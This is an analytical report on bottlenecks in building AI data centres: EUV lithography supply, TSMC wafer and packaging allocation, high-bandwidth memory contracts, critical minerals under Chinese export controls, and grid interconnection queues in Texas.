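ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025 and plans to make about 65 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). It intends to raise its capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and is considering raising it by at least another 30 per cent in 2028. Tom's Hardware calculates that with both increases ASML could make about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. In October ASML expected demand to exceed even this expanded capacity, and some customers were asking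 about machines for 2029 and 2030. The 17 machines it sold in the third quarter brought in €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each.

Chipmakers can also get more from each machine. The current model handles up to 230 wafers an hour, and its successor, due in early 2027, will handle 260. ASML also sells upgrades for older machines, which add capacity sooner than a new factory could. Each wafer needs many exposures. If it needed 20 on EUV machines, for example, one machine running nonstop at 230 wafers an hour could do the EUV exposures for about 8,000 wafers a month.

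Foundries compete for these machines with memory makers, which provided 46 per cent of ASML's equipment revenue in the third quarter. TSMC said in July that it saw no bottleneck in its expansion plans because it books tools well in advance. Even if that is true, smaller rivals may still run short of tools. Taiwan accounted for 32 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in the quarter, more than any other market.

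### How TSMC divides scarce capacity

TSMC doesn't auction its capacity. Its customers, and the cloud companies that buy from them, send it forecasts for several years ahead. Wei discounts these forecasts. He said in July that he believes each customer is honest, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because chief executives are paid to be aggressive. Two designers may also be hoping to supply the same data centre, so adding up their forecasts would count its demand twice.

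TSMC checks the progress of the data centres, down to the buildings and racks, to make sure its chips won't sit in storage. A delay at a building site or an electric utility can therefore reduce how much capacity TSMC decides to add.

TSMC has to pay for a factory years before it knows whether customers will order enough chips to fill it. It raised its capital budget for 2026 from $52–56 billion in January to $60–64 billion in July, and kept it there in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). TSMC has given no figure for 2027. Wallstreetcn reports that analysts expect about $75 billion on average, with UBS forecasting as much as $90 billion.

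There is better evidence that TSMC misjudged demand than that it caused the shortage by holding back. Cliff Hou, a senior executive, said that by July the company needed 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first estimated, Tom's Hardware reports. Scarcity surely helps TSMC's gross margin, which was 67.7 per cent in the second quarter, but Wei has said repeatedly that he doesn't want to leave business to competitors. Asked in July whether demand for the most advanced wafers exceeded supply by more than 30 to 50 per cent, he would say only that the gap was "very big".

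Customers can improve their position by committing early. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that leading chipmakers were securing more long-term commitments from their customers. TSMC will raise prices by 5 to 10 per cent in 2027 and may charge a further 10 to 15 per cent for high-performance chips ordered above the committed volume, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *Why Is TSM Stock Rising Today?* (2026). TSMC is also reportedly considering an increase of up to 20 per cent for CoWoS packaging, but hasn't confirmed it. In November, TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reported that some customers might have to pay in advance. Prepayment favours rich chip designers and moves part of the risk of overbuilding from TSMC to its customers.

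These price increases are too small to ration the chips, because hardly any buyer would give up its place to avoid them. *TSMC’s Price Hikes Could Show Which AI Chip Stocks Have Real Pricing*, from the investor site MarketBeat, a weak source, puts a 2-nanometre wafer at roughly $30,000. If one wafer yielded processors for only 20 GPUs, the silicon would cost $1,500 per GPU, or $108,000 for a rack of 72. That is about 1.2 per cent of the $9.1 million that Bernstein estimates for a Rubin rack, so a 25 per cent premium on the wafers would add 0.3 per cent to the cost of the rack.

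TSMC could charge far more. Wei told analysts that he envied a memory maker's 86 per cent margin. But he said that customers couldn't survive a sudden four- or fivefold price increase and that TSMC depended on their trust. Because prices stay below the level at which demand would match supply, TSMC's managers have to choose whom to serve. They also influence which kinds of chip get made. Wei said that TSMC works with its customers to divide wafers between CPUs, GPUs and custom accelerators, which all need the same advanced processes.

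### Who holds the capacity

TSMC does not publish each customer's share, so the available figures come from analysts and unnamed people in the supply chain. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) cites such people as saying that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity in September. Apple sells no accelerators, but it competes with AI companies for wafers to make chips that go mainly into phones and computers. Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, had recently obtained more 3-nanometre capacity for its AI chips.

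聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* reports a forecast of 2027 packaging demand by DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news and research company. Nvidia is expected to remain the largest customer for CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging technology, and to want about 400,000 more wafers than in 2026. Broadcom and MediaTek, which help Google make its TPUs, are expected to want 393,000 wafers between them, about 18 per cent of the total.

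Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia to get more wafers but a smaller share of TSMC's CoWoS packaging, according to *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026). It expects AMD's share to grow because AI agents need more CPUs, which AMD makes alongside its GPUs. MarketBeat claims that Nvidia has secured about 60 per cent of the packaging expansion for 2026 and 2027. The DIGITIMES forecast implies a lower figure for 2027. If TSMC packaged about 1.27 million wafers in 2026, Nvidia's extra 400,000 would be about 45 per cent of the 2027 increase.

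### How much packaging there is

In July Wei said that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. By October TSMC still couldn't fully meet demand, despite large yearly expansions, according to the Taiwanese news site NOWnews. TSMC publishes no count of CoWoS wafers, so every number in this table comes from other sources.

| CoWoS wafers a month | Amount | Origin |
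|---|---|---|
| Capacity in 2026 | over 106,000 | industry estimates cited by the research firm TrendForce, via Tom's Hardware |
| Capacity in 2026, higher estimate | about 130,000 | a market figure of unclear origin |
| Capacity in 2027 | at least 200,000 | market talk reported by Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* |
| Target for 2027 | 227,000 | industry estimates cited by TrendForce, via Tom's Hardware |
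| Average customer demand in 2027 | about 180,000 | DIGITIMES, via 聯合新聞網 |

Estimates of TSMC's capacity don't show whether the shortage will last through 2027, because that depends on when the new lines open. DIGITIMES puts demand for the whole year at 2.165 million wafers. Packaging 227,000 wafers a month all year would come to 2.7 million, but forecasters often quote the rate a factory will reach by the end of a year. If TSMC started 2027 at 106,000 wafers a month and rose steadily to 227,000, it would average 166,500 a month and package about 2 million in total, about 8 per cent less than customers want. Starting at 130,000 and ending at 200,000 gives nearly the same total, so the estimates disagree less than they seem to.

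DIGITIMES also expects 26 million high-end accelerators for cloud data centres to ship worldwide in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8 per cent of them, or 22.3 million. That is 10.3 accelerators per wafer across 2.165 million wafers. The true number is probably a little higher, since some of the wafers carry CPUs.

A rough geometric check supports this. One lithography exposure covers at most 26 by 33 millimetres, and TSMC already makes packages 5.5 times that area with a yield above 98 per cent, according to 聯合新聞網. Fifteen of these would exceed the area of a 300-millimetre wafer, and rectangles waste space at a circular edge, so about ten of the largest packages per wafer is plausible. TSMC plans packages of 14 times the exposure area for 2028. Each will hold more dies and memory, but far fewer will fit on a wafer, so a forecast in wafers can't be converted directly into a number of accelerators.

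### Accelerators and wafers for one gigawatt

The number of GPUs that a site can run is

*N* = 72 × *P* / (*r* × 1.14 × *c*)

where *P* is the facility's power, *r* is the power of a rack of 72 GPUs, and 1.14 and *c* (1.2 to 1.4) are Epoch AI's multipliers for networking and cooling.

Bernstein estimates 3,557 Rubin racks per gigawatt, or about 256,000 GPUs. That implies 281 kilowatts of facility power for each rack, of which the rack itself would draw roughly 175 to 205 kilowatts. Nvidia's own specification of 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt site works out to 400,000 per gigawatt. A rack would then draw only about 115 to 130 kilowatts, not much more than the previous generation.

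Nvidia may be assuming that operators run the chips below full power. Its 100-megawatt figure may also cover only the computing equipment, in which case one gigawatt of facility power would run about 290,000 to 330,000 GPUs. Bernstein's figure of 256,000 is safer for planning the campus.

At 10.3 accelerators per wafer, 256,000 GPUs need about 25,000 packaging wafers and 400,000 need about 39,000. Rubin has two large processor dies, so its package is probably bigger than average. If only eight fitted on a wafer, the campus would need between 32,000 and 50,000 wafers. The 36 CPUs in each rack may also need some advanced packaging. At 106,000 wafers a month, packaging the GPUs for one campus would occupy all of TSMC's CoWoS lines for one to two weeks.

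At Bernstein's ratio, the 26 million accelerators in DIGITIMES's forecast would need about 100 gigawatts if they all used as much electricity as Rubin. Many use less, but even at half of Rubin's power they would fill about 50 one-gigawatt campuses in a single year. TSMC therefore has good reason to look at data-centre building sites before it adds packaging lines.

### Plans to widen supply

| Addition | When it should begin to count | Whose date |
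|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Trainium 3 accelerators, some of them packaged by Intel | first half of 2027 | DIGITIMES |
| TSMC's second factory in Arizona | third quarter of 2027 | TSMC |
| CPU packaging by ASE and Amkor | during 2027, with 65,000 wafers a month by year-end | DIGITIMES |
| Another 3-nanometre factory in Tainan | first half of 2028 | TSMC |
| Google's next TPU, packaged by Intel | first half of 2028 | DIGITIMES |
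| Interposers from GlobalFoundries | first half of 2028 | the companies' plan |
| TSMC's third factory in Arizona | 2028 at the earliest | TSMC |

The quickest way to add capacity is to use existing plants. TSMC is converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips and trying to get more wafers out of each factory. It expects its 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027, 聯合新聞網 reports. New production lines need tools, which now take longer to arrive. Lead times used to be three to six months and are now as much as eight, according to Tom's Hardware, while Chen reports at least seven to nine. TSMC has reportedly stopped haggling with equipment makers this year and ordered at existing prices to get its tools on time.

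Outside packagers will help with CPUs first. DIGITIMES expects AMD's Venice and Nvidia's Vera processors to raise demand for CoWoS-like packaging at ASE and Amkor to 466,000 wafers in 2027, 5.5 times the 2026 level. Each CPU they package frees capacity at TSMC for accelerators. Intel's packaging method, EMIB, could also take some accelerator work off TSMC's lines. It embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate where two dies meet, which can make a large package cheaper than one with an interposer under all the dies.

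GlobalFoundries has agreed to make silicon interposers in the United States for TSMC under a five-year contract worth $2 billion. TSMC will still need assembly lines, testers and memory to build accelerators with them.

Wei welcomed Intel's packaging in July because customers who can package more accelerators will buy more TSMC wafers. Alternatives like Intel's weaken TSMC's control of packaging but barely affect its control of fabrication. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that people in the supply chain heard TSMC assert its bargaining power more openly on its October call. Wei confirmed then that TSMC was discussing Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, and insisted that TSMC would have to operate any plant it took part in.

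TSMC has raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion, but it has no firm schedule for the latest $100 billion, which it says will depend on the market. Little of that money can produce chips in time for a data-centre campus that needs its racks in 2027.

### What a stoppage in Taiwan would remove

The market analyst Zavier Wong told AFP that TSMC "sits at the very centre of the AI ecosystem" and that every leading AI chip runs through its factories (The Straits Times, *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter*, 2026). The second claim is slightly too strong if it includes Chinese accelerators made by Chinese foundries, but it describes the chips available to American developers well.

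An earthquake, a blockade or a war could stop production there. Data centres would keep running on the chips they already have, and designers could ship finished stock for a while. After that, deliveries of nearly all new Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon accelerators would stop. DIGITIMES forecasts that TSMC will package an average of about 1.9 million accelerators a month in 2027, and most of its packaging plants are in Taiwan. Supply of the remaining 14 per cent, which Intel or others will package, would also be disrupted, because many of them contain processors made by TSMC.

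Arizona would replace only a small part of this. Its second factory won't produce in volume until the third quarter of 2027, and wafers made in Arizona also need packaging. If the Taiwanese packaging lines alone stopped, factories elsewhere could keep making processors, but there wouldn't be enough capacity to assemble them.

Samsung and Intel run advanced foundries, but a designer would have to adapt its chips to their processes, and Wei's five years suggest how long a full move can take in normal times. In an emergency, companies would accept higher costs and worse chips to move faster. They would still need lithography machines, and ASML plans to make only about 85 standard EUV machines in 2027.

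TSMC's expansion will reduce this dependence slowly. It is building 13 advanced factories and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years, compared with five or six abroad, according to Wallstreetcn's account of the October call. Overseas plants cost more to run, and TSMC expects them to lower its gross margin by as much as three to four percentage points in later years. Customers and the American government want more production outside Taiwan, but most of the capacity TSMC is adding to end the shortage will be on the island.

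## Securing memory, minerals and gases

TSMC cannot finish an accelerator without the memory that goes beside its processors. Three companies make this memory, and by late 2026 they had promised most of their 2027 output. Chipmakers also use metals and gases that come from a few countries, especially China. The amounts they need are small and usually cheap, but a government that licenses exports can withhold them.

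### What high-bandwidth memory does

An accelerator can take longer to read data from memory than to do calculations with it. A chatbot writes its reply in small pieces, and for each piece the chips have to read much of the model from memory again. Nvidia says Rubin's memory delivers 22 terabytes a second, so the GPU could read all 288 gigabytes in about 13 milliseconds. An ordinary server memory module delivers about 50 gigabytes a second and would need almost six seconds for the same amount.

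Both kinds of memory are DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. To make HBM, a manufacturer grinds DRAM dies very thin, stacks about a dozen of them, and connects them through metal-filled holes in the silicon. The stack sits millimetres from the processor, which allows about 2,000 data connections, compared with 64 for an ordinary module.

HBM needs more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as conventional DRAM, and the ratio is rising with each generation, according to Micron's Manish Bhatia (S&P Global, 2026). The vertical connections take up space that could hold memory cells, and stacking lowers yield. If each of 12 dies had a 99 per cent chance of surviving assembly, only 89 per cent of the stacks would work. Samsung expects its next two generations of HBM to constrain supply further because they have larger dies and more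 wiring steps, as Kwon (2026) reports in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*.

### Memory for one gigawatt

The 256,000 Rubin GPUs in Bernstein's one-gigawatt site need 288 gigabytes of HBM each, for a total of about 74 petabytes. Nvidia's more optimistic figure of 400,000 GPUs would raise the total to 115 petabytes. Each Rubin GPU has eight stacks of HBM, the same number that Business Standard gives for Blackwell, so 256,000 GPUs need about two million stacks.

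With 12 DRAM dies in each stack, the campus needs about 25 million dies. Assuming 400 dies from each wafer end up in working stacks, that would take about 61,000 wafers. In October 2025 OpenAI was seeking 900,000 memory wafers a month for its Stargate sites, which SK Hynix said was more than twice the world's HBM capacity, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). As a rough estimate, world capacity was therefore below 450,000 wafers a month, and one campus would have used at least four days of it.

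Memory supply is tight because many campuses need it at once. If all 26 million accelerators in DIGITIMES's forecast for 2027 had as much HBM as Rubin, they would need about 520,000 wafers a month. Many will have less, and capacity has grown since 2025.

The HBM for the campus would cost about $3.9 billion at the price Bernstein expects in 2027, up from $1.2 billion at the old price. Even at the higher price, HBM is only $1.1 million of the $3.2 million that Bernstein allows for memory and storage in each rack. Most of the rest is for ordinary DRAM and flash storage, so a shortage of these can delay the racks too.

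HBM also uses wafers that could go to other products. If a gigabyte of HBM takes as much wafer area as three gigabytes of ordinary memory, the wafers for the campus's HBM could have made about 221 petabytes of that memory, enough for 14 million laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

### How three companies divide the supply

Accelerator designers such as Nvidia, rather than the campus developer, normally buy the HBM, while cloud companies and server makers buy the ordinary memory. They increasingly buy through long-term agreements, which commit a supplier and a customer to set volumes for several years.

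SK Hynix is the largest HBM maker, with almost half of the market by Nomura's figures and about 57 per cent by an older estimate. In its third-quarter results, SK Hynix (2026) said it had agreements with 14 major customers, typically for five years, covering more than half of its total capacity in 2027 and 2028. Prices under these agreements can move with the market, but only within an agreed range. The company told investors that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars*. That claim includes volumes still under discussion, for which no contract has been signed.

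Kwon reports that Samsung's HBM for 2027 is also sold out and that customers keep asking for more. Samsung has long-term memory contracts with ten large customers, is negotiating with ten others, and wants such contracts to cover 60 to 70 per cent of its capacity in 2030.

Micron had signed 26 agreements by the end of September. These brought in $32 billion of financial commitments, mostly cash deposits, and most of its 2027 HBM was under agreement, according to The Business Times' *Micron’s AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells*. MarketBeat's *Micron Technology Sees Tighter Memory Supply Through 2028, Plans Buyback Restart*, an automated summary of a company event, describes the terms. Some contracts fix the price, some set a price floor and ceiling, and some fix only the volume. They include take-or-pay clauses, which require customers to pay for the agreed volume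 even if they no longer want it. Micron returns the deposits later in the contract. Its earlier agreements often lasted one year.

These terms favour customers that can commit cash years ahead. SK Hynix says it also considers customers' financial health, their access to funding and the readiness of the rest of their supply chain before it decides how much capacity to build. A company that lenders distrust may therefore also find memory harder to get. Korea JoongAng Daily cites local reports that the Chinese companies Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were seeking contracts for server memory, some running to 2035, although American rules restrict sales of HBM to China.

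### The shortage of 2026

The memory makers had sold much of their 2026 supply before the year began. Micron, for example, finished allocating its 2026 HBM in the last quarter of 2025. Prices then climbed. SK Hynix's average DRAM price rose more than 25 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and its operating margin reached 80 per cent.

The prices of ordinary DRAM and HBM affect each other. A wafer yields less than a third as many bits of HBM as of ordinary DRAM, so HBM has to sell for more than three times as much per gigabyte to bring in the same revenue per wafer. When phone and server makers bid up the price of ordinary DRAM, accelerator designers have to pay more for HBM, or memory makers have a reason to move wafers back to ordinary DRAM.

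Buyers of consumer electronics have lost out so far. In February the research firm Gartner forecast that PC shipments would fall 10.4 per cent in 2026 and smartphone shipments 8.4 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*. The PC forecast now looks too mild. Omdia, another research firm, estimates that worldwide PC shipments fell 21.2 per cent in the third quarter from a year earlier, according to Business Standard. An Asus executive in India told the paper that memory's share of a device's cost had risen from 10–15 per cent to nearly half in two years. Indian shipments of phones costing less than 10,000 rupees fell 65 per cent in the first half of 2026. Samsung lost money on phones and network equipment in the third quarter while its chip division made a record profit, according to *Samsung sees AI memory demand outstripping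 supply, raising cost concerns* (Mathur, 2026).

New plants will add supply gradually.

| Plant | Expected date |
|---|---|
| SK Hynix, M15X, South Korea | full capacity by the end of 2026 |
| SK Hynix, Yongin phase 1, South Korea | full-scale operation in 2027 |
| Micron, first Idaho plant and Tongluo, Taiwan | mid-2027 |
| SK Hynix, HBM packaging at Cheongju, South Korea | end of 2027 |
| Samsung, P5 at Pyeongtaek, South Korea | by 2028 |
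| Micron, second Idaho plant and Japan | mid-2028 |

Micron says a new plant doesn't affect the market until a few quarters after its first wafers. According to Platform Aeronaut's *MU 3Q26 transcript*, the company blames slow construction on permitting, shortages of skilled workers and the need for more energy infrastructure. Each new generation of DRAM technology also adds fewer bits per wafer than the last, so memory makers need more factory space to keep growing.

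SK Hynix has repeatedly extended its forecast of how long the shortage will last. In October 2025 it expected HBM supply to stay tight through 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025). In March 2026 Chey Tae-won, chairman of its parent group, predicted another four to five years of shortage and said wafer supply was more than 20 per cent below demand. In October 2026 the company forecast that demand would exceed supply through 2030.

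A simple calculation makes 2030 a plausible date for HBM supply to reach today's demand. SK Hynix says customers want twice as much HBM as it can supply, according to The Business Times' *SK Hynix unveils US$75 billion shareholder return plan after posting record profit*. Micron expects its overall memory supply to grow by slightly more than 20 per cent a year in 2027 and 2028. If HBM supply grew by 22 per cent a year, it would double in three and a half years, by spring 2030. It could grow faster if the makers diverted still more wafers from other products. Demand could also fall, and some of today's requests may be double-counted or never become orders.

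A memory maker negotiating five-year contracts gains from customers' fear of a long shortage. The evidence for a shortage is much stronger for 2027 and 2028, because Samsung and Micron also expect tight supply in those years and customers have put down deposits. SK Hynix's forecast for 2030 depends on how much AI companies will want to spend by then, which it can't know.

### Where the minerals and helium go

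| Material | Main uses in AI hardware and chipmaking | Main producers |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | lasers for optical links; efficient power converters | China, 99% of primary output |
| Germanium | silicon-germanium parts of transistors; optical fibre | China, roughly 60% of refined output |
| Rare earths | magnets in the motors of chipmaking machines, pumps and wind turbines; polishing powders and protective coatings | China, 69% of mining and 90% of processing |
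| Tungsten | tiny metal contacts and wiring inside chips | China, 79% of mine output |
| Helium | cooling wafers during etching; flushing equipment and finding leaks | the United States and Qatar, from natural gas |

Akimitsu compiles China's shares of gallium, rare earths and tungsten, mostly from US Geological Survey data. The germanium figure is a commonly quoted estimate. A GPU's processor dies are mostly silicon, so gallium matters chiefly for the lasers and power electronics around them, which a rack still needs to work.

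Helium is vulnerable in a different way. Maruccia's *SK Hynix boss says the memory chip shortage is going to last* mentions a drone strike on a helium facility in Qatar in early 2026, during the conflict with Iran. Qatar normally produces about a third of the world's supply. Companies ship helium as an extremely cold liquid that slowly boils off and can usually stay in its container for only about six weeks. A chipmaker can capture and reuse some of its helium, but it can't easily stockpile several years' supply. The strike did not stop memory production, and SK Hynix shipped about 10 per cent more DRAM in the third quarter than in the second.

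### A price rise and a loss of supply

Under Akimitsu's cost-share formula, the percentage rise in a product's cost is the percentage rise in an input's price multiplied by *θ*, the input's share of the cost. Memory makes up a large share of a laptop's cost. If *θ* is one half, a 20 per cent rise in the price of memory raises the laptop's cost by 10 per cent, and some customers will stop buying.

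By contrast, gallium probably accounts for very little of a rack's cost. Akimitsu calls its share of a chip's cost negligible but gives no figure, so suppose a Rubin rack contains 100 grams at $1,000 a kilogram. The gallium would then cost $100, about 0.001 per cent of the rack's $9.1 million cost. If the price of gallium rose tenfold, the rack would cost another $900, or 0.01 per cent more. The extra cost for all 3,557 racks in a one-gigawatt campus would be $3.2 million out of $47.3 billion.

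Now suppose the gallium is unavailable. The number of racks that manufacturers can build is at most

*G* / *x*

where *G* is the gallium they can get and *x* is the amount in each rack. If *G* is zero and nothing can replace the metal, they can't build any. The lack of about $356,000 worth of gallium would hold up racks worth $32 billion.

The small quantities involved also weaken the threat. The whole campus needs 356 kilograms of gallium, while the world produces 909,000 kilograms a year. Japan's 0.3 per cent of primary output, about 2,700 kilograms, would be enough for seven campuses. Rack makers would have to outbid other buyers, but they could afford almost any price. Under these assumptions, a cutoff would stop production only if it were almost complete and lasted longer than the stocks. The true margin is smaller, because factories that make gallium wafers need more gallium than ends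 up in the finished parts.

### China's licences and bans

China has used export controls on these materials several times since 2023.

| Start | Measure | After the US–China truce of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium exports to any country | left in place |
| December 2024 | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | suspended until 27 November 2026, except for military users |
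| February 2025 | Licences for tungsten and four other metals | left in place |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them | left in place |
| October 2025 (announced) | Licences for five more rare earths and for some foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths | suspended until 10 November 2026 |

The October 2025 rules would have affected AI most directly. China planned to review licence applications case by case for rare earths used to make advanced logic or memory chips. It also claimed authority over foreign-made products in which Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. It suspended the rules before most of them took effect. Unless Beijing renews them, both suspensions will expire in November 2026 and the measures will return. Licensing continues either way, so Chinese officials can still delay or refuse individual shipments.

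The price of gallium outside China rose sharply after the controls, as Akimitsu notes. But no major chipmaker is publicly known to have stopped production for lack of gallium or germanium, and output of accelerators and memory kept growing. The ban was a weak test of whether China could disrupt chipmaking, because it covered the United States, while most advanced chip factories are in Taiwan and South Korea. Buyers in other countries could still apply for licences, and some metal reached American customers through them.

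The April 2025 controls had a clearer effect, but on car production. Ford closed a Chicago plant for about a week that May because it was short of rare-earth magnets. A cutoff might not stop a chip factory as quickly, because carmakers use far more of these magnets than chipmakers do and tend to hold small stocks of parts.

### How long the alternatives take

Stockpiles that companies have built in advance help immediately. Solid gallium and germanium keep for years, and the gallium for one campus would take up only about 60 litres, roughly the volume of a car's fuel tank. Rare earths are harder to stockpile because factories need particular alloys and finished magnets as well as the raw elements.

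Recycling can provide a little more. Manufacturers recover gallium from production scrap, but hardly any comes from old electronics. Akimitsu puts scrap at about 25 per cent of tungsten supply, while companies collect fewer than 5 per cent of rare-earth magnets at the end of their useful life. Engineers can also use less of these elements in each product, and rare-earth use per product is nearly 30 per cent below its 2010 level. Replacing the elements is much harder, since ferrite magnets are only about a tenth as strong as neodymium ones.

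Gallium production could expand without new mines. Companies outside China refine about a third of the world's alumina, the material smelted into aluminium, but throw away nearly all the gallium in it. Akimitsu cites an assessment that existing alumina and zinc plants could supply five times current production. The plants would have to add equipment to recover the metal, which might take a year or two where the owner is willing.

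Rare earths take longer to secure. A mine takes four to five years to build even at a known deposit, and a decade or more if the deposit must first be found. The ore then needs a refinery. China holds about half of the world's rare-earth reserves, but Brazil has another quarter, so geology doesn't prevent other countries from building an alternative supply.

Investors have good reason to hesitate, because Chinese producers can cut prices until a new refinery fails. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese metal arrived. Governments can offset this risk by guaranteeing a price, as the United States did in 2025 for the rare-earth company MP Materials. A guarantee for gallium would be cheap compared with an AI campus. Even at $1,000 a kilogram, the world's annual output would cost about $900 million, less than 2 per cent of Bernstein's estimate for a one-gigawatt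 campus.

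## Connecting to the electricity grid

The accelerators for the one-gigawatt campus cannot run until an electric utility supplies power, which can take longer than making the accelerators. The developer applies to a local utility, but other bodies also have a say because a user of this size affects lines and power stations far away.

### Enough electricity, but not where and when the campus needs it

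Gillett (2026) argues in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* that America has enough electricity for its data centres and that the problem is getting it to them. The first claim is plausible when measured over a year. A one-gigawatt campus running at 70 per cent of its capacity would use about 6.1 terawatt-hours annually, less than 0.2 per cent of what American power stations generate.

A grid has to meet demand even in the busiest hour of the year. Demand on the main Texas grid averaged about 53 gigawatts in 2024. Its record, set on 22 July 2026, is 91 gigawatts, according to *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026). Many power stations therefore stand idle for much of the year, but on a few hot days the grid has little spare capacity. A data centre keeps running through those peak hours unless it agrees to cut back.

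The electricity also has to reach the site. Power spreads over every connected path, so buying the output of a distant plant doesn't reserve a route for it. A line that carries too much current overheats and sags. Operators must leave enough spare capacity on each line for the power that would shift onto it if another line failed, so a line running at half its capacity may have no room for a new customer.

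Finally, the campus needs a substation, where large transformers lower the voltage. Manufacturers build these transformers mostly to order, and in 2025 the research firm Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at about 128 weeks. Utilities also have less practice at expanding than they once did, which Rob Gramlich of the consulting firm Grid Strategies blames on about 25 years of flat demand (Arshad, 2026, *A ‘mismatch in timing’*).

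### From application to live connection

The utility owns the local wires and deals with the customer. In much of the country, a separate grid operator runs the transmission network across a wider region. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) does this for most of Texas, and PJM does it for all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois. State commissions regulate utilities and their retail prices. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity markets. It has little power over ERCOT, whose grid lies within Texas and has few links to neighbouring grids.

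| Stage | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The developer names a site, a size and an opening date | The utility |
| Deposit | The developer pays for a study and posts security | The utility, under rules from the state commission or grid operator |
| Study | Engineers work out which lines and substations need upgrading | The utility and the grid operator |
| Upgrade agreement | The developer commits to pay for equipment and often for a minimum level of service | The utility and the developer, on terms that the state commission or FERC oversees |
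| Construction | Contractors build the substation and any new lines | The utility and its suppliers; the state for major new lines |
| Energising | The utility switches on the supply | The utility and, for large users in Texas, ERCOT |

In the study, planners simulate the grid with the new campus on it, then remove a transformer, line or generator to see whether the rest would cope. If it wouldn't, somebody has to build more equipment. Planners also have to consider what happens if the campus suddenly stops drawing power. Many data centres switch to backup power at the first dip in voltage, so a single fault can remove several of them from the grid within seconds. Under some conditions ERCOT can lose only about 3.2 gigawatts of demand at once without trouble, according to McEntush, writing for the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and three campuses draw about that much.

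Developers must therefore submit a computer model of how their equipment will behave. Of the 290 models that ERCOT (2026) had reviewed by August, only about 18 per cent were acceptable at the first attempt.

McEntush estimates that fully connecting a large data centre takes 5 to 10 years. Utilities increasingly connect such sites in phases, which would let the campus open its first buildings while work on the larger lines continues.

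### Two different queues

Proposed power stations and large electricity users wait in separate interconnection queues. In Texas the two queues are almost the same size, which makes them easy to confuse. In a July presentation to the state senate, ERCOT (2026) showed about 474 gigawatts of requests from large users and about 464 gigawatts of proposed generators. Solar farms and batteries make up 72 per cent of the generator queue, and many of them, like many of the large users' projects, will never be built.

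In July the data vendor DC Hub mistakenly divided the Texas user queue by a national total for generators and announced that Texas had 39 per cent of all the queued demand in the United States. It withdrew the figure in October in a correction to *ERCOT's interconnection queue holds 427 GW* (2026). Gillett's median wait of 55 months in 2023 is also for power plants, so the campus developer can't use it to estimate how long a new user will wait.

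### Why Texas has 474 gigawatts of requests

By the end of 2024, large users had asked ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, for 63 gigawatts. About 14 months later the total was 233 gigawatts, according to BIC Magazine's *Texas grid sees 233 GW in data center requests*. By June 2026 it was 474 gigawatts, more than five times ERCOT's record peak demand, and data centres made up about 90 per cent of it. *Texas has 474GW of data centre requests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that data centres have requested more than 700 gigawatts across the country. Texas therefore has about three-fifths of the national total.

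Most of these projects will not be built. Developers apply at several sites, planning to build at whichever gets power first, and some have no customer, land or money. Until this year, a developer could join the queue just by filling in an information form, according to Texas Public Radio's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026). These requests produced a forecast that peak demand would reach 368 gigawatts in 2032, which ERCOT itself disavowed.

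Even with the new charges, extra applications cost a developer little compared with the value of opening sooner. Since 8 October a developer has had to pay $100,000 for a study and post a deposit of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for one gigawatt. ERCOT can reassign the capacity of a project that falls two years behind, but McEntush notes that the developer forfeits only 20 per cent of the deposit, plus whatever the utility has spent. A developer that applied for one gigawatt at each of five sites and built at only one would forfeit $10 million at each of the other four. With study fees, the failed applications would cost about $40 million, not counting the utilities' expenses. Jensen Huang puts the revenue from a one-gigawatt site at $40 billion a year, so opening a week earlier would be worth about $770 million. Even if his figure is ten times too high, the extra week would be worth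 about $77 million, which is more than the failed applications would cost.

A higher penalty would discourage speculation but could discourage developers from withdrawing projects they no longer want. An earlier draft of the Texas rules would have returned only 20 per cent of the remaining deposit to a developer who withdrew, according to The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Developers and legislators objected, partly because the state wanted the queue to shrink.

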